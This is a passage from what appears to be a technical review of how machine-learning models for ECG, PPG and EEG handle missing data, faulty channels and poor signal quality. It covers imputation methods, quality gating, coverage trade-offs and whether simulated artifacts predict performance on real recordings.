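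Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, combined a mask with a rule for how long to trust an old reading. Their starting point was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state, of what it has read. Their version, GRU-D, also receives the mask and the time since each variable's last measurement. It fills a gap in two steps:

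decay factor = exp(−max(0, w × time since last value + b))

estimate = decay factor × last value + (1 − decay factor) × average

Training sets w and b separately for each variable. The decay factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the gap lengthens, so the estimate moves from the last value toward the average. This is because the body tends to return to its normal state, which makes an old abnormal reading less informative over time. The last row of the table uses w = 0.35 per minute and b = 0. Two minutes after the last reading, the decay factor is 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100. GRU-D also fades its state during a gap, which weakens the influence of older patterns.

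Che and colleagues tested whether this helps predict which intensive-care patients will die in the hospital. They used the first 48 hours of data from two public collections, including vital signs and laboratory results, in which more than 80% of values were missing. The table shows the AUROC of the same kind of network with different ways of handling the missing values.

| Treatment of gaps | MIMIC-III (19,714 admissions) | PhysioNet 2012 challenge |
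|---|---|---|
| Average filling | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Smooth curve through the known values | 0.818 | 0.760 |
| Learned imputation (MissForest) | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Simple filling plus mask and time since last value | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

Filling gaps with a fitted curve did worst, and MissForest, which estimates missing values with decision trees, barely improved on filling them with the average. GRU-D did best on both datasets, but its lead was modest. On the PhysioNet data it beat the plain mask by 0.02, while results varied by about 0.01 across the five test splits.

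Some of the gain may come from informative missingness, since the amount of missing data in these records was correlated with death. Che and colleagues tested this by deleting values from 378 recordings of hand gestures so that the gaps were strongly, weakly or not at all related to the correct answer. The plain mask worked well when the relation was strong but failed when it was weak, apparently because the network learned from an uninformative pattern. GRU-D performed steadily throughout. A mask alone can therefore do harm, and Che and colleagues warn that GRU-D may also gain little, or even fail, where gaps carry no information.

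GRU-D's decay rule also needs a last observed value. *In-Advance Prediction of Pressure Ulcers via Deep-Learning-Based Robust Missing Value Imputation* points out that no such value exists if a variable is missing at the start of a recording.

### Why waveforms are harder

Heart rate changes slowly enough that the last reading is a fair guess to fill a gap. ECG voltage changes much faster and can rise to the top of a QRS spike and return to baseline within two tenths of a second. Carrying the last ECG sample forward, or letting it decay toward the average, produces a flat line that looks like a heart without electrical activity. A useful estimate has to put each missing heartbeat in the right place and give it the right shape.

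*PulseImpute* (Xu, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for filling gaps in ECG and PPG signals. The ECG gap patterns come from a study in which 169 people wore sensors in daily life. Of those gaps, 69% lasted 3 to 9 seconds, long enough to hide about four to eleven heartbeats at 75 beats per minute, and 2% lasted more than a minute. The researchers cut the same patterns out of clean five-minute hospital ECGs, filled the gaps with ten methods and ran a heartbeat detector on the results, counting a beat as correct if it fell within 50 milliseconds of the true one. They did the same for PPG with gaps from a wrist sensor.

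| Filling method | ECG, mean squared error | ECG, F1 for heartbeats | PPG, F1 for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average filling | 0.028 | 0.01 | No beats found |
| Linear interpolation | 0.047 | 0.01 | No beats found |
| Repeating the main frequencies | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| DeepMVI | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Xu and colleagues' network | 0.019 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

DeepMVI had performed best on ten other kinds of data, from air quality to sales, but it filled the ECG gaps with an almost constant line. Two other networks, trained to produce realistic output, filled them with convincing heartbeats in the wrong places. Supporters of masks worry most about gaps filled this way.

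Xu and colleagues' network is a transformer, which compares every part of its input with other parts. To fill a missing sample, it uses up to nine seconds of surrounding signal to find places elsewhere in the recording with a similar shape, such as the same phase of other heartbeats. It performed far better than the other methods, but for every 100 heartbeats hidden in the ECG gaps, it restored only about 52 and added about 11 false ones. None of the methods could fill gaps of up to a minute. The network also cannot use other heartbeats to restore an abnormal rhythm that occurs only during the gap, because the rest of the recording contains no example of it.

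In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested how filling gaps affects diagnosis. They removed one continuous block, covering 10% to 50% of each ten-second ECG, filled the gap using different methods, and passed the results to classifiers trained on complete recordings. Their network gave the best results for labels that describe the rhythm or the shape of the waves, but it did poorly on diagnostic labels, where plain average filling did better. The researchers suspect that the network made the QRS spikes too short, which misleads a classifier when a diagnosis depends on their height. If they are right, average filling did better because the classifier was less likely to treat a flat line as evidence for a diagnosis.

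### Lost channels

A network can often make up for a missing channel by using the others, because neighboring sensors record the same event from different positions. *BIOT* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023) describes a transformer that cuts each channel separately into short pieces, for example one second long, and attaches to each piece a code for its channel and its position in time. The transformer leaves out any piece with missing values and processes the rest, so a recording with gaps becomes a shorter input and needs neither filled-in values nor a mask.

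Yang and colleagues tested BIOT and five rival networks by deleting up to five half-second segments from each EEG channel, up to four whole channels, or both, choosing the number at random each time. Every network got worse as more data disappeared, but BIOT's performance fell less than its rivals'. Losing channels hurt more than losing segments, even though the segment test removed about 25% of the data on average from these five-second, 16-channel recordings and the channel test only 12.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that deleting segments still leaves some information from every channel. The rivals received zeros in place of the missing data and no mask, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of BIOT's advantage an ordinary network with a mask would match.

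In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) also used zeros, but trained the network on inputs that contained them. They developed an atrial fibrillation detector from one collection of 67,432 ECGs. Their training alterations included randomly blanking leads, as in TolerantECG. They then blanked leads in 64,529 ECGs from other sources without changing the network or its threshold.

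| Leads available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.978 |
| 6 chosen at random | 0.977 |
| 2 chosen at random | 0.963 |
| Lead II only | 0.968 |
| Lead I only | 0.932 |
| Lead aVF only | 0.911 |
| Lead III only | 0.779 |

Half the leads gave almost the same AUROC as all 12, probably because atrial fibrillation changes the rhythm in every lead at once. Losing leads might reduce accuracy more for a diagnosis that depends on a local change in a few leads. The results for single leads varied widely. Lead II points roughly along the path of the electrical wave through the upper chambers, so it shows the P wave well. Lead III shows it poorly, and with lead III alone the network detected only 33% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, against 88% with all 12 leads. An earlier version of the experiment, with 280 ECGs and only 17 cases, ranked lead aVF above lead II, so lead rankings from small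 tests may be unreliable.

The network also did well on real two-lead recordings from portable monitors, with an AUROC of 0.963 on one collection (105 patients) and 0.995 on another (47 people). But on the second collection, its predicted probability of atrial fibrillation averaged 20%, when the true rate was 9%. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the old analog tapes the recordings came from, and the missing leads may also have contributed.

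They removed a component that adjusts how strongly the network relies on each of its internal signals. This made no measurable difference with all 12 leads, but it lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 with lead II alone. A developer simplifying a network could therefore discard a useful component after testing it only with all leads present.

### Channels that fail without going silent

A broken electrode often keeps producing values. If its channel picks up only surrounding electrical noise, there are no missing values for a mask to mark, so the program must first detect that the channel is faulty.

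Vasko, Aume and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Robustness of Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Automatic Detection and Removal*, studied this problem in a man with paralyzed limbs and a 96-channel sensor implanted in his brain. A network translated the recorded activity into one of four imagined hand movements or rest. The researchers put a masking layer before the network to multiply each healthy channel by 1 and each damaged channel by 0. The rest of the network keeps its structure and learned weights. Those weights are then updated using the network's own predictions on new recordings as the correct answers, so the patient doesn't have to repeat the calibration.

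The team simulated damage by replacing the most informative channels with mixtures of signals from three channels that had really failed. Without damage, the network chose correctly in 90% of time steps, while always answering "rest" would have scored 61.5%. With 20 channels corrupted, the network with the masking layer stayed above 85%. The unprotected network did no better than chance, even though its training had included randomly switching off half of its connections, a common way to reduce reliance on any one input. The masking layer also matched a network retrained from scratch without the damaged channels until about 30 of the 96 had failed. With 15 channels corrupted, masking raised accuracy by 24 points with the weight updates and by 15 without them.

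These results come from one person and assume that the program finds every damaged channel immediately. Vasko and colleagues' detector tracks measurements such as electrical resistance and the similarity between channels, and acts only after two abnormal sessions in a row, which could take days. It therefore suits lasting damage, but would respond too late to an electrode that loses contact for ten minutes while a patient turns over.

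*Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering* (Banville, Wood and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that adapts within a single window of signal and needs no list of faulty channels. For each window, a small network computes a new set of weights from how strongly each channel varies and how closely the channels vary together. Each output is a weighted sum of all the channels. The method sets weights close to zero to exactly zero, so it can drop a channel completely. In one example, it subtracted one electrode's signal from that of its counterpart on the other side of the head. When the researchers replaced one of the two signals with noise, the method shifted that electrode's weight toward an electrode on the forehead and kept the comparison between left and right.

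In tests on hospital EEGs, adding the strongest noise to random channels of a six-channel recording reduced ordinary networks' accuracy in deciding whether an EEG was normal by at least 34.6%. Training on randomly corrupted channels cut the loss to between 5.3% and 10.5%, and dynamic spatial filtering improved the results by up to a further 7.5%. Under heavy corruption, a network that used two channels beat networks that used six or 21, presumably because the larger networks had come to depend on channels that were now noisy.

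In Banville and colleagues' tests, the weights also fell for noisy channels, so a technician could use them to spot a bad electrode. By contrast, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, combined heart, brain, movement and speech measurements in a small transformer whose weights stayed nearly equal however reliable each sensor was. The weights in a version with a separate quality input did follow reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.78, though much of the testing used simulated people.

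### Random gaps and real ones

Most of these tests delete data at random, but real losses are harder to handle, partly because they last longer. In their diagnosis experiment, Xu and colleagues removed 30% of a ten-second ECG, or three seconds of signal. When they removed it as about 60 scattered pieces of 50 milliseconds, which imitates lost wireless packets, most heartbeats remained partly visible and many filling methods did well. When they removed the same amount in a single block, as when a sensor comes loose, every method did worse. The single block is also the more realistic test, because loose or badly attached sensors cause about 85% of missing data in wearable recordings, according to a study that Xu and colleagues cite. Yang and colleagues' half-second deletions are closer to the scattered pieces. A typical gap from the daily-life ECG study would have erased most or all of one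 of their five-second windows.

Real faults also affect several channels together. For example, a loose limb electrode can spoil all but one lead of an ECG. If the left-arm electrode comes off, lead II survives, and Mishra and colleagues' network would still have an AUROC of about 0.97, provided that a program detected and blanked the spoiled leads. If the right-arm electrode comes off, only lead III survives, because it connects the left arm and the left leg, and the AUROC would be about 0.78. The AUROC was 0.963 with two leads chosen at random, so an average over random choices hides a common fault that would severely weaken the detector. Developers could easily test for this by removing all the leads that a loose electrode would spoil, instead of removing leads at random.

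Banville and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they repeated their experiment with real faults. The task was to identify sleep stages in 98 overnight recordings that people had made at home with a four-electrode headband. They trained on the cleaner recordings and tested on the 17 noisiest. Training on randomly corrupted channels, which had helped greatly in the simulations, made an ordinary network worse on average. Combining it with dynamic spatial filtering raised the median accuracy, averaged over the five sleep stages, from 58.4% to 65.0%, and accuracy improved on all 17 recordings.

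In the simulations, a simple version of the filter that used only the strength of each channel did as well as the full version, because the artificial noise was independent across channels. At home, noise often appeared in several channels at once, and the method outperformed the others only when it used information about how the channels varied together. The home test was small and used one brand of headband, but it suggests that simulations can favor the wrong design as well as overstate accuracy.

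Simulated gaps may have realistic lengths but fall at unrealistic times. Xu and colleagues copied the gap patterns of people going about their day onto the ECGs of hospital patients, so the gaps were unrelated to what the heart was doing. On a wearable device, the movement that loosens a sensor often speeds up the heart as well. Real gaps may therefore hide the heartbeats that differ most from those around them, and a method that borrows from neighboring beats is least able to restore these.

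## Checking signal quality and withholding a result

Neither a mask nor noisier training data can help when a recording contains too little of the signal to support a diagnosis. The program can instead measure the recording's quality and give no result if the quality is too low.

The argument for withholding a result applies to every model. If an artifact has wiped out all evidence of the P waves in an ECG, no network can use them to tell patients apart, but its score still looks just like one based on a clean recording.

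Such scores can mislead doctors. In *Photoplethysmography-based atrial fibrillation detection in patients after crytpogenic stroke*, patients who had had a stroke of unknown cause wore a smartwatch for 28 days, and its software reported atrial fibrillation in 16 of them (43%). Earlier long-term monitoring studies had found it in 12% to 14% of such patients. For the first 48 hours, the patients also wore a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder. Where the watch had reported atrial fibrillation, the Holter recordings showed only noise or extra beats. A quality check might have caught the noise, but not the extra beats, which are a real part of the heart's rhythm. False reports matter because doctors usually treat atrial fibrillation after a stroke with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

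Withholding a result has little downside when the patient can simply record again, and a second recording also provides new information about the patient. *SweetDeep* (2025), which describes a diabetes screening app, excludes an ECG if fewer than 10% of its heartbeats pass quality control. The app would ask the user to repeat a poor recording. Lai and colleagues used a network to detect misplaced or loose electrodes before the ECG is uploaded, so that users can correct them.

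### Scoring quality

The simplest quality checks are rules. The rule in *Improved Confidence-Interval Estimations Using Uncertainty Measure and Weighted Feature Decisions* starts by detecting the beats in a 20-second segment and checking whether the heart rate is between 40 and 180 beats per minute. Other rules detect flat lines. For example, Boudet and colleagues treated long runs of identical fetal heart rates as missing.

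Rule-based quality checks need very little computation, but noise can pass them by chance. Krishnan and Janakiraman tested this in *CardioFusion-AI* (2026) by replacing signals with noise that contained no heartbeat and checking whether the "beats" a detector found had a plausible rate and regular spacing. The check passed 27% of the ECG windows and 14% of the PPG windows.

A stricter check cuts out a short piece of signal around each beat, averages the pieces into a template, and calculates how closely each beat correlates with it. Real heartbeats from one person usually look alike, while bursts of noise do not. On the windows without a heartbeat, Krishnan and Janakiraman's template score averaged 0.19 for ECG and 0.05 for PPG, compared with 0.95 or more when a heartbeat was present.

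Another method compares the beats found by two heartbeat detectors. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) credits Clifford and colleagues with quality indices based on the agreement between several detectors and on the consistency of the intervals between beats. If one detector finds 12 beats, a more noise-sensitive one finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, they have found 17 different beats and agree on 10, for a score of 10/17, or 0.59. A clean recording would score close to 1.

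All these checks are biased toward regular heart rhythms. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that simple artifact detectors can reject atrial fibrillation as corrupted data. One remedy is to develop the check on recordings that include irregular rhythms. *A Deep Learning Approach for Featureless Robust Quality Assessment* does this with recordings that mostly alternate between normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation.

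Learned classifiers of signal quality are trained on human judgments. In *Lightweight ResNet-Based Deep Learning for Photoplethysmography Signal Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark good and bad stretches of PPG from a wrist device, then labeled each 30-second segment "good" if more than 80% of it was marked good. They trained small networks of about 60,000 weights to predict the label, trying 22 versions with different inputs and layers.

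On seven new patients with the same wrist device, every version had an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.97 for telling good segments from bad ones. On 14 recordings from intensive-care patients at another hospital, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The version that was best on the wrist device, by a tiny margin, scored only 0.71 on the intensive-care recordings, where the version that was worst on the wrist device scored highest. Both test sets were small, but choosing a version by its wrist-device score would have been a poor choice for the intensive-care recordings.

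The advantage of learned classifiers over rules can also be slight. In *Evaluating ECG Signal Quality Assessment Methods on Real-World Wearable Data*, a deep network was 88.5% accurate on a synthetic benchmark but 75.0% accurate on a class-balanced test set of real wearable ECGs, only 4% better in relative terms than a rule-based method. The network needed 5.5 seconds of computation per segment and the rules about 6 milliseconds, so the rules look like the better choice for a watch that runs all day on a small battery.

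### The "noisy" class in the 2017 Challenge

A diagnostic network can also learn to label a recording as unreadable instead of giving a diagnosis, if its training data include a class for such recordings. In 2017, PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference held a public competition to detect atrial fibrillation in short single-lead ECGs. It drew 75 competitors, according to *Application of Dense Neural Networks for Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*. The public data consisted of 8,528 recordings of 9 to 61 seconds from the KardiaMobile portable device. Experts had sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and "noisy", for unrecognizable recordings.

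The class counts for these recordings differ between papers. The table compares the counts in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* and *Artificial Neural Network for Atrial Fibrillation Identification in Portable Devices*. The second paper lists only the three rhythm classes, so its "noisy" count in the table is 8,528 minus the sum of those three.

| Label | *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* | *Artificial Neural Network* |
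|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm | 5,154 | 5,050 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 771 | 738 |
| Other rhythm | 2,557 | 2,456 |
| Noisy | 46 | 284 |

The most likely explanation is that experts relabeled the data and moved about 240 recordings into the noisy class. If so, a network trained on the first set of labels learned to diagnose rhythms from recordings that the second set classes as too noisy to read, including about 33 first labeled as atrial fibrillation. The first set is still in use, and *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* reports its counts for normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation.

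The noisy class is also very small, at 0.5% of the recordings by one count and 3.3% by the other, so a network trains on few examples of the many forms that noise can take. Each recording also has only one label, so a minute-long ECG with ten bad seconds is labeled either readable or noisy as a whole.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of people or recordings for which a system gives a result. Suppose 1,000 people each record an ECG, and the system rejects 22% of the recordings and is right on 95% of the rest. Its coverage is 78%, and of the 780 recordings it accepts, it gets 741 right and 39 wrong. Only about 74% of the people receive a correct result, even though the model's reported accuracy would be 95%.

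Khunte and colleagues cite a smartwatch trial, published in 2019, with similar figures. Of the 650 patients with a cardiologist's diagnosis, 142 (22%) had PPG recordings that were unsuitable for analysis. For the other 508, the algorithm was 96.1% accurate, with a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 98.2%. It was therefore correct for about 488 patients, or 75% of the 650. If recordings were unsuitable equally often in patients with and without atrial fibrillation, the algorithm detected about 73% of those who had it.

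The 508 participants were hospital patients, and nearly half had atrial fibrillation, although Khunte and colleagues call this a screening study. The rejection rate could therefore be different among ordinary smartwatch owners. Khunte and colleagues also cite *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) as evidence that poor signals are common and that quality varies considerably between manufacturers.

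Repeat recordings should raise coverage, but probably by less than they would if failures were independent. If each attempt failed independently 22% of the time, two attempts would leave only 5% of people without a result, and about 90% would receive a correct one. In the smartwatch trial, though, the software of a separate mobile ECG device also failed to interpret the recordings of 101 of the 142 rejected patients. Some causes of failure, such as a tremor, would also spoil the next attempt. Khunte and colleagues add that community screening programs may not be able to repeat each person's recording until the quality is good enough.

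The right strictness depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Suppose the model would be right on 60% of the 220 rejected recordings. Reporting them would add 132 correct results and 88 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong result does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. In general, if p is the chance that a result is correct, the system should report it when

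harm of a wrong result / benefit of a correct one < p / (1 − p)

The limit is 19 when p is 0.95 and 1 when p is 0.5. Alerts and all-clears need separate limits because errors in each cause different kinds of harm. If the patient can easily record again, the system should withhold doubtful results more readily, since a new recording can replace them.

In continuous monitoring, a quality check rejects hours of a person's recording instead of excluding the person. *Continuous 24-h Photoplethysmogram Monitoring Enables Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* reports that the researchers discarded 69.5% of the daytime data from patients who were up and about with a PPG wristband. It cites another study in which 32.2% of the data was indeterminate. Experts rated only 52% to 59% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' wrist recordings as good.

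A patient who is always in atrial fibrillation can be diagnosed from a few usable stretches of signal. Short episodes are harder to catch, especially if the system waits for several usable windows in a row before it raises an alert. Oloko-Oba and colleagues say this requirement can delay detection. If 30.5% of daytime windows were usable and they fell at random, only 3% of sequences of three windows would be fully usable. In practice, usable windows cluster when the wearer is still, so coverage is better at rest and worse during activity.

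Published accuracy figures can cover a small part of the time a device is worn. In *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse*, 40 adults each wore a smartwatch for an average of 42 minutes while imitating everyday movements. The algorithm was 98.1% accurate on 314 noise-free 30-second segments. Those segments total 157 of roughly 1,680 minutes of wear, so unless the researchers left out data for other reasons too, the accuracy figure describes about 9% of the time.

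### Weighting by quality instead of rejecting

A hard gate discards any signal whose quality score falls below a cutoff. According to *Integrating a Multimodal Digital Device for Continuous Perioperative Monitoring*, the Huawei Watch D discards any frame of signal with a quality index below 0.8. It therefore ignores a frame that scores 0.79 but gives full weight to one that scores 0.81. A system can instead use the score as an input. For example, in *Quality-Aware Signal Processing Mechanism of PPG Signal for Long-Term Heart Rate Monitoring*, Beh, Yang and Wu (2024) use it to choose how to process each signal.

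Yan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *SQUWA*, built quality into a network that detects atrial fibrillation from 30 seconds of PPG.

1. The network combines the signal with its first and second derivatives, which show how fast it is changing and how fast that change speeds up or slows down.
2. Convolutional layers turn the combined signal into a sequence of short pieces, each described by a list of numbers, and a recurrent layer reads the pieces in order.
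3. A separate network, trained beforehand to tell good PPG from bad, gives each piece a quality value.
4. An attention step gives each piece a weight based on its quality, and the last layer makes the diagnosis from the weighted sum.

The formulas for the attention step reduce to a simple one. At each position in the recording, the network computes a number c from what it has read, and the weight of piece j, with quality q, is

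weight of piece j = exp(c × q_j) / sum of exp(c × q) over all pieces

Suppose a recording has three pieces with qualities 1, 1 and 0.2. If c is 3, the two good pieces get weights of 0.48 each and the bad one gets 0.04. If c is 0, each gets a third. The formula allows c to be negative, which would favor the bad pieces, so the design depends on training to find a sensible value. Yan and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that good pieces received larger weights.

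The weights depend only on differences in quality within a recording. If all three pieces had a quality of 0.2, each would get a weight of one third, just as if all three were perfect. SQUWA can therefore use a partly corrupted recording, but it still gives a diagnosis when the whole recording is bad, so it also needs a gate.

Yan and colleagues trained SQUWA on 5.8 million segments from 13,432 hospital patients, using labels from bedside monitors. They estimate that about a quarter of these labels were wrong. With an extra step to limit the effect of the wrong labels, SQUWA reached its best area under the precision-recall curve on external test data, 0.89, compared with 0.86 for models trained on both ECG and PPG. This comparison does not show how much the quality weights contributed, because SQUWA also differs from the other models in how it combines the signal with its derivatives. The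 quality network was trained on data from only 13 stroke patients on hospital monitors, while at least two of the three test sets came from wrist devices.

With two sensors, a network can shift weight from the worse signal to the better one. Krishnan and Janakiraman compared eight ways of estimating heart rate from ECG and PPG. They used only synthetic signals because no public dataset has both signals with damage of known severity. They generated eight-second windows with a known heart rate, in which each signal was clean, mildly, moderately or severely corrupted, or missing. In two of the eight methods, a small network called a gate gives each signal a share of the weight but never withholds a result. In one of these two methods, the gate also receives the quality scores.

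When one signal was missing, both gates moved weight to the other. With PPG missing, the gate that received quality scores had an average error of 1.56 beats per minute, close to the 1.48 of a network that used only ECG. Giving both signals equal weight produced an error of 5.77. But when both signals were present and one was worse, the gates hardly responded, and the correlation between a signal's weight and its quality was only 0.10 to 0.24. Krishnan and Janakiraman conclude that detecting a missing sensor and judging a poor one are different problems.

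The test may also have been poorly suited to training the gates to respond to corruption, because shifting weight away from a corrupted ECG would have barely reduced the error. The average ECG quality score fell only from 0.99 for clean signals to 0.95 for severely corrupted ones, and the ECG-only network's error was no higher on corrupted ECGs (1.52) than on clean ones (1.86). The gates might have learned more from a task that depends on small waves. A third method, attention between the two signals, had the lowest overall error (1.66, against 1.99 and 2.06 for the gates), but none of the differences among the three methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

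Hempel and colleagues, whose work Oloko-Oba and colleagues review, found that excluding low-quality smartwatch segments did not necessarily help. A quality check improves accuracy only if its score predicts the errors of the model it is used with. A network trained on noisy recordings may still perform well on much of the data that the check rejects. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* notes that most methods for assessing ECG quality do not test whether the heart rates computed afterward are reliable. Kamel and Nadeem did test this and showed that discarding the riskiest restored ECGs lowered the heart-rate error.

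A system can also consider the model's score and the signal's quality together. Oloko-Oba and colleagues suggest that a high risk score from a poor signal should lead to a new measurement or a check with another sensor, instead of an immediate alert. This avoids both alarming the patient over noise and silently discarding a warning that might be real.

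## Whether simulated artifacts predict performance on real recordings

Most of the evidence for all four responses comes from corruption tests, in which researchers deliberately damage good recordings. Critics object that these tests measure robustness to the simulator, and that a model can pass them without performing any better when a patient shivers or rolls over in bed. Some results support this objection. CleanCTG's detector found 99.9% of injected artifacts but only 83.4% of those that clinicians had marked in real recordings, and Lai and colleagues concluded from two months of ordinary use that their simulated artifacts were far from enough. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a primer on wearable ECGs, recommends testing models in conditions closer to everyday use instead of pursuing high scores on fixed, curated datasets.

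Defenders of simulation value it because researchers know the correct answer even when noise makes a trace unreadable, can set the severity exactly, and can change one thing at a time. Real recordings with reliable labels are also scarce. Pedroso and Khera (2025), in *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening*, cite a figure of 1.1 billion wearable users, but the data are fragmented, and few collections link them to the wearers' diagnoses. The US research program All of Us has Fitbit data from 13,000 participants, but only as summaries such as daily step counts, which researchers cannot use to test a model that reads waveforms.

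*Training neural networks with synthetic electrocardiograms* (2021) describes a heartbeat detector trained entirely on widely varied computer-generated ECGs. It performed well on real single-lead recordings of atrial fibrillation, including some with inverted or oddly shaped spikes that the researchers had not specifically simulated. Most of its false detections came from noise, which was absent from this version's training data, or from spikes that pointed downward. It failed completely on one highly abnormal spike. A network trained on real ECGs did better on that spike, probably because its training data included something similar.

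### How real artifacts differ from added ones

Real noise comes and goes, but a single SNR for a whole recording doesn't show this. Suppose one second of a ten-second ECG contains noise with ten times the power of the signal, and the other nine seconds are clean. Averaged over the recording, the noise has the same power as the signal, so the SNR is 0 dB. Steady noise at 0 dB would distort every heartbeat, but this burst obscures only about one. Real artifacts also combine, as when a patient's movement stretches the skin, tenses a muscle and loosens an electrode at once.

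The cause of an artifact often changes the body too. Suppose a developer takes a PPG from a resting person whose heart beats 65 times a minute and adds the arm movement of a brisk walk, at 110 steps a minute. The two rhythms are far apart, so a network can learn to treat the slower one as the heartbeat. In someone who is really walking, the heart may beat at about 110 times a minute too, and that rule fails. Movement can also weaken the signal. Charlton and colleagues found that the wrist signal shrank when people stood up with the arm hanging. Adding noise to a recording made lying down will not reproduce that.

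Even the "clean" recordings contain some noise. Venton and colleagues note that their filter left a different amount in each ECG. If an ECG still has noise at 15 dB and a researcher adds more at 24 dB, the true SNR is about 14.5 dB. The clean and 24 dB tests are then nearly identical, so a small difference between their scores doesn't show that the model is robust. Adding noise to synthetic ECGs would avoid the problem, but Venton and colleagues warn that the results might be harder to apply to real patients.

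Devices differ in ways that added noise does not capture. Many researchers train single-lead models on lead I from hospital ECGs because smartwatches also record lead I. According to *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG* (2025), the two versions differ substantially in sensor, noise and measurement method. Papers do not always make clear which version they tested. For their test, Khunte and colleagues added noise from a portable device to hospital ECGs, but *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning* describes it as unclear whether the test included recordings made directly on wearable devices.

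Using the same stress-test noise for training and testing makes this worse. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 ECGs and adds a random ten-second segment of the same half-hour noise recording to each. The chance that any given second of the recording is missing from the training set is about 0.4%. If the test noise comes from that recording too, almost all of it was already in the training data. A good score may then mean that the network has learned that particular half hour of noise, which was recorded from a few volunteers in the early 1980s.

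### Detecting noise in four datasets

Kalpande, Sahu and Lone (2025), in *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources*, tested whether a program trained to detect noise in one ECG dataset can detect it in another. The program finds the heartbeats in a 20-second window, computes 19 measures of their spacing, and uses a random forest to classify the window as clean or noisy. It is simpler than a deep network, and it assesses signal quality without making a diagnosis.

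Three of their datasets were large enough for training. One came from 101 people who gave a two-minute speech while seated. Another came from 15 people who wore a sensor for at least a day during ordinary activities. The researchers made the third by adding muscle and electrode-motion noise from the stress test database to a standard collection of annotated ECGs, at 24, 0 and −6 dB. The table shows the accuracy for each combination of training and test dataset, with cross-validation when the two were the same. The last row gives the accuracy of a program that always outputs "clean".

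| Training data | Tested on speech | Tested on daily life | Tested on simulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 96.1% | 99.0% | 80.8% |
| Daily life | 91.3% | 99.7% | 82.9% |
| Simulated noise | 93.9% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| None (always "clean") | 85.7% | 96.7% | 60.3% |

The model trained on simulated noise did well on both sets of real recordings, and on the speech data it beat the model trained on daily-life data. The models trained on real noise did much worse on simulated noise. Kalpande and colleagues suggest that the simulated set was more useful for training because it had 12,780 noisy windows, against 163 in the speech data and 2,644 in the daily-life data. If so, simulation has an advantage, because developers can produce as many noisy examples as training needs.

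The labels may also explain the poor scores in the last column. In the real datasets, annotators marked a stretch as noisy when they could not see the heartbeats. In the simulated set, the researchers labeled a window noisy if they had added noise to it, even at 24 dB, where the signal has about 250 times the power of the noise. Kalpande and colleagues state that heartbeats are no longer visible at their chosen noise levels, but that can hardly be true at 24 dB, where Li and colleagues describe the noise as barely perceptible. If a third of the noisy windows were at 24 dB, they made up about 13% of the test, and a program that sensibly called them clean could not have scored above 87%. The program trained on both real datasets scored 86.5%. The low scores may therefore reflect a poor definition of noise in the simulation more than any weakness in the programs.

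The researchers also recorded six people while they sat, stood moving their hands, and walked. On the 211 windows from these recordings, accuracy was 87.7% after training on speech, 86.7% after training on simulated noise and 75.8% after training on daily life. Training on speech and simulated noise together gave the best result, 88.2%. This small test suggests that simulated noise can be as useful for training as real noise recorded in a different situation, and that combining the two is sensible.

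### Real noise graded by severity

Researchers with a second sensor can grade the noise in real recordings instead of simulating it. In *Benchmarking Feature-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Under Varying Signal Quality*, Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues sorted PPG recordings into several noise levels by how much the wearer was moving, which they measured with the recording device's accelerometer. The recordings came from patients with suspected atrial fibrillation, an intensive-care database and elderly patients at high risk. At each level, the researchers ranked 52 features that earlier studies had used to detect atrial fibrillation, such as variation in the interval between beats.

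The ranking changed with the noise level and the dataset. Features that ranked high on good recordings often ranked lower as movement increased. Most earlier studies had removed poor recordings before choosing their features, so they may have chosen features that work only at rest. Zhao and colleagues used hand-designed features, but a deep network trained on clean recordings probably has the same problem, because it also learns to rely on whatever is most useful in its training data.

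On real recordings, performance fell gradually as movement increased. In simulated tests, such as Li and colleagues' test of DeepArrhythmia, it stayed nearly flat and then dropped. Both patterns can be right because recordings with similar amounts of movement still differ in noise type and SNR. Some are already past the point where the model fails while others are not, so the average declines smoothly. The accelerometer is also an imperfect measure of signal quality because it does not detect, for example, a loose strap on a still wrist.

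### From hospital ECGs to real devices

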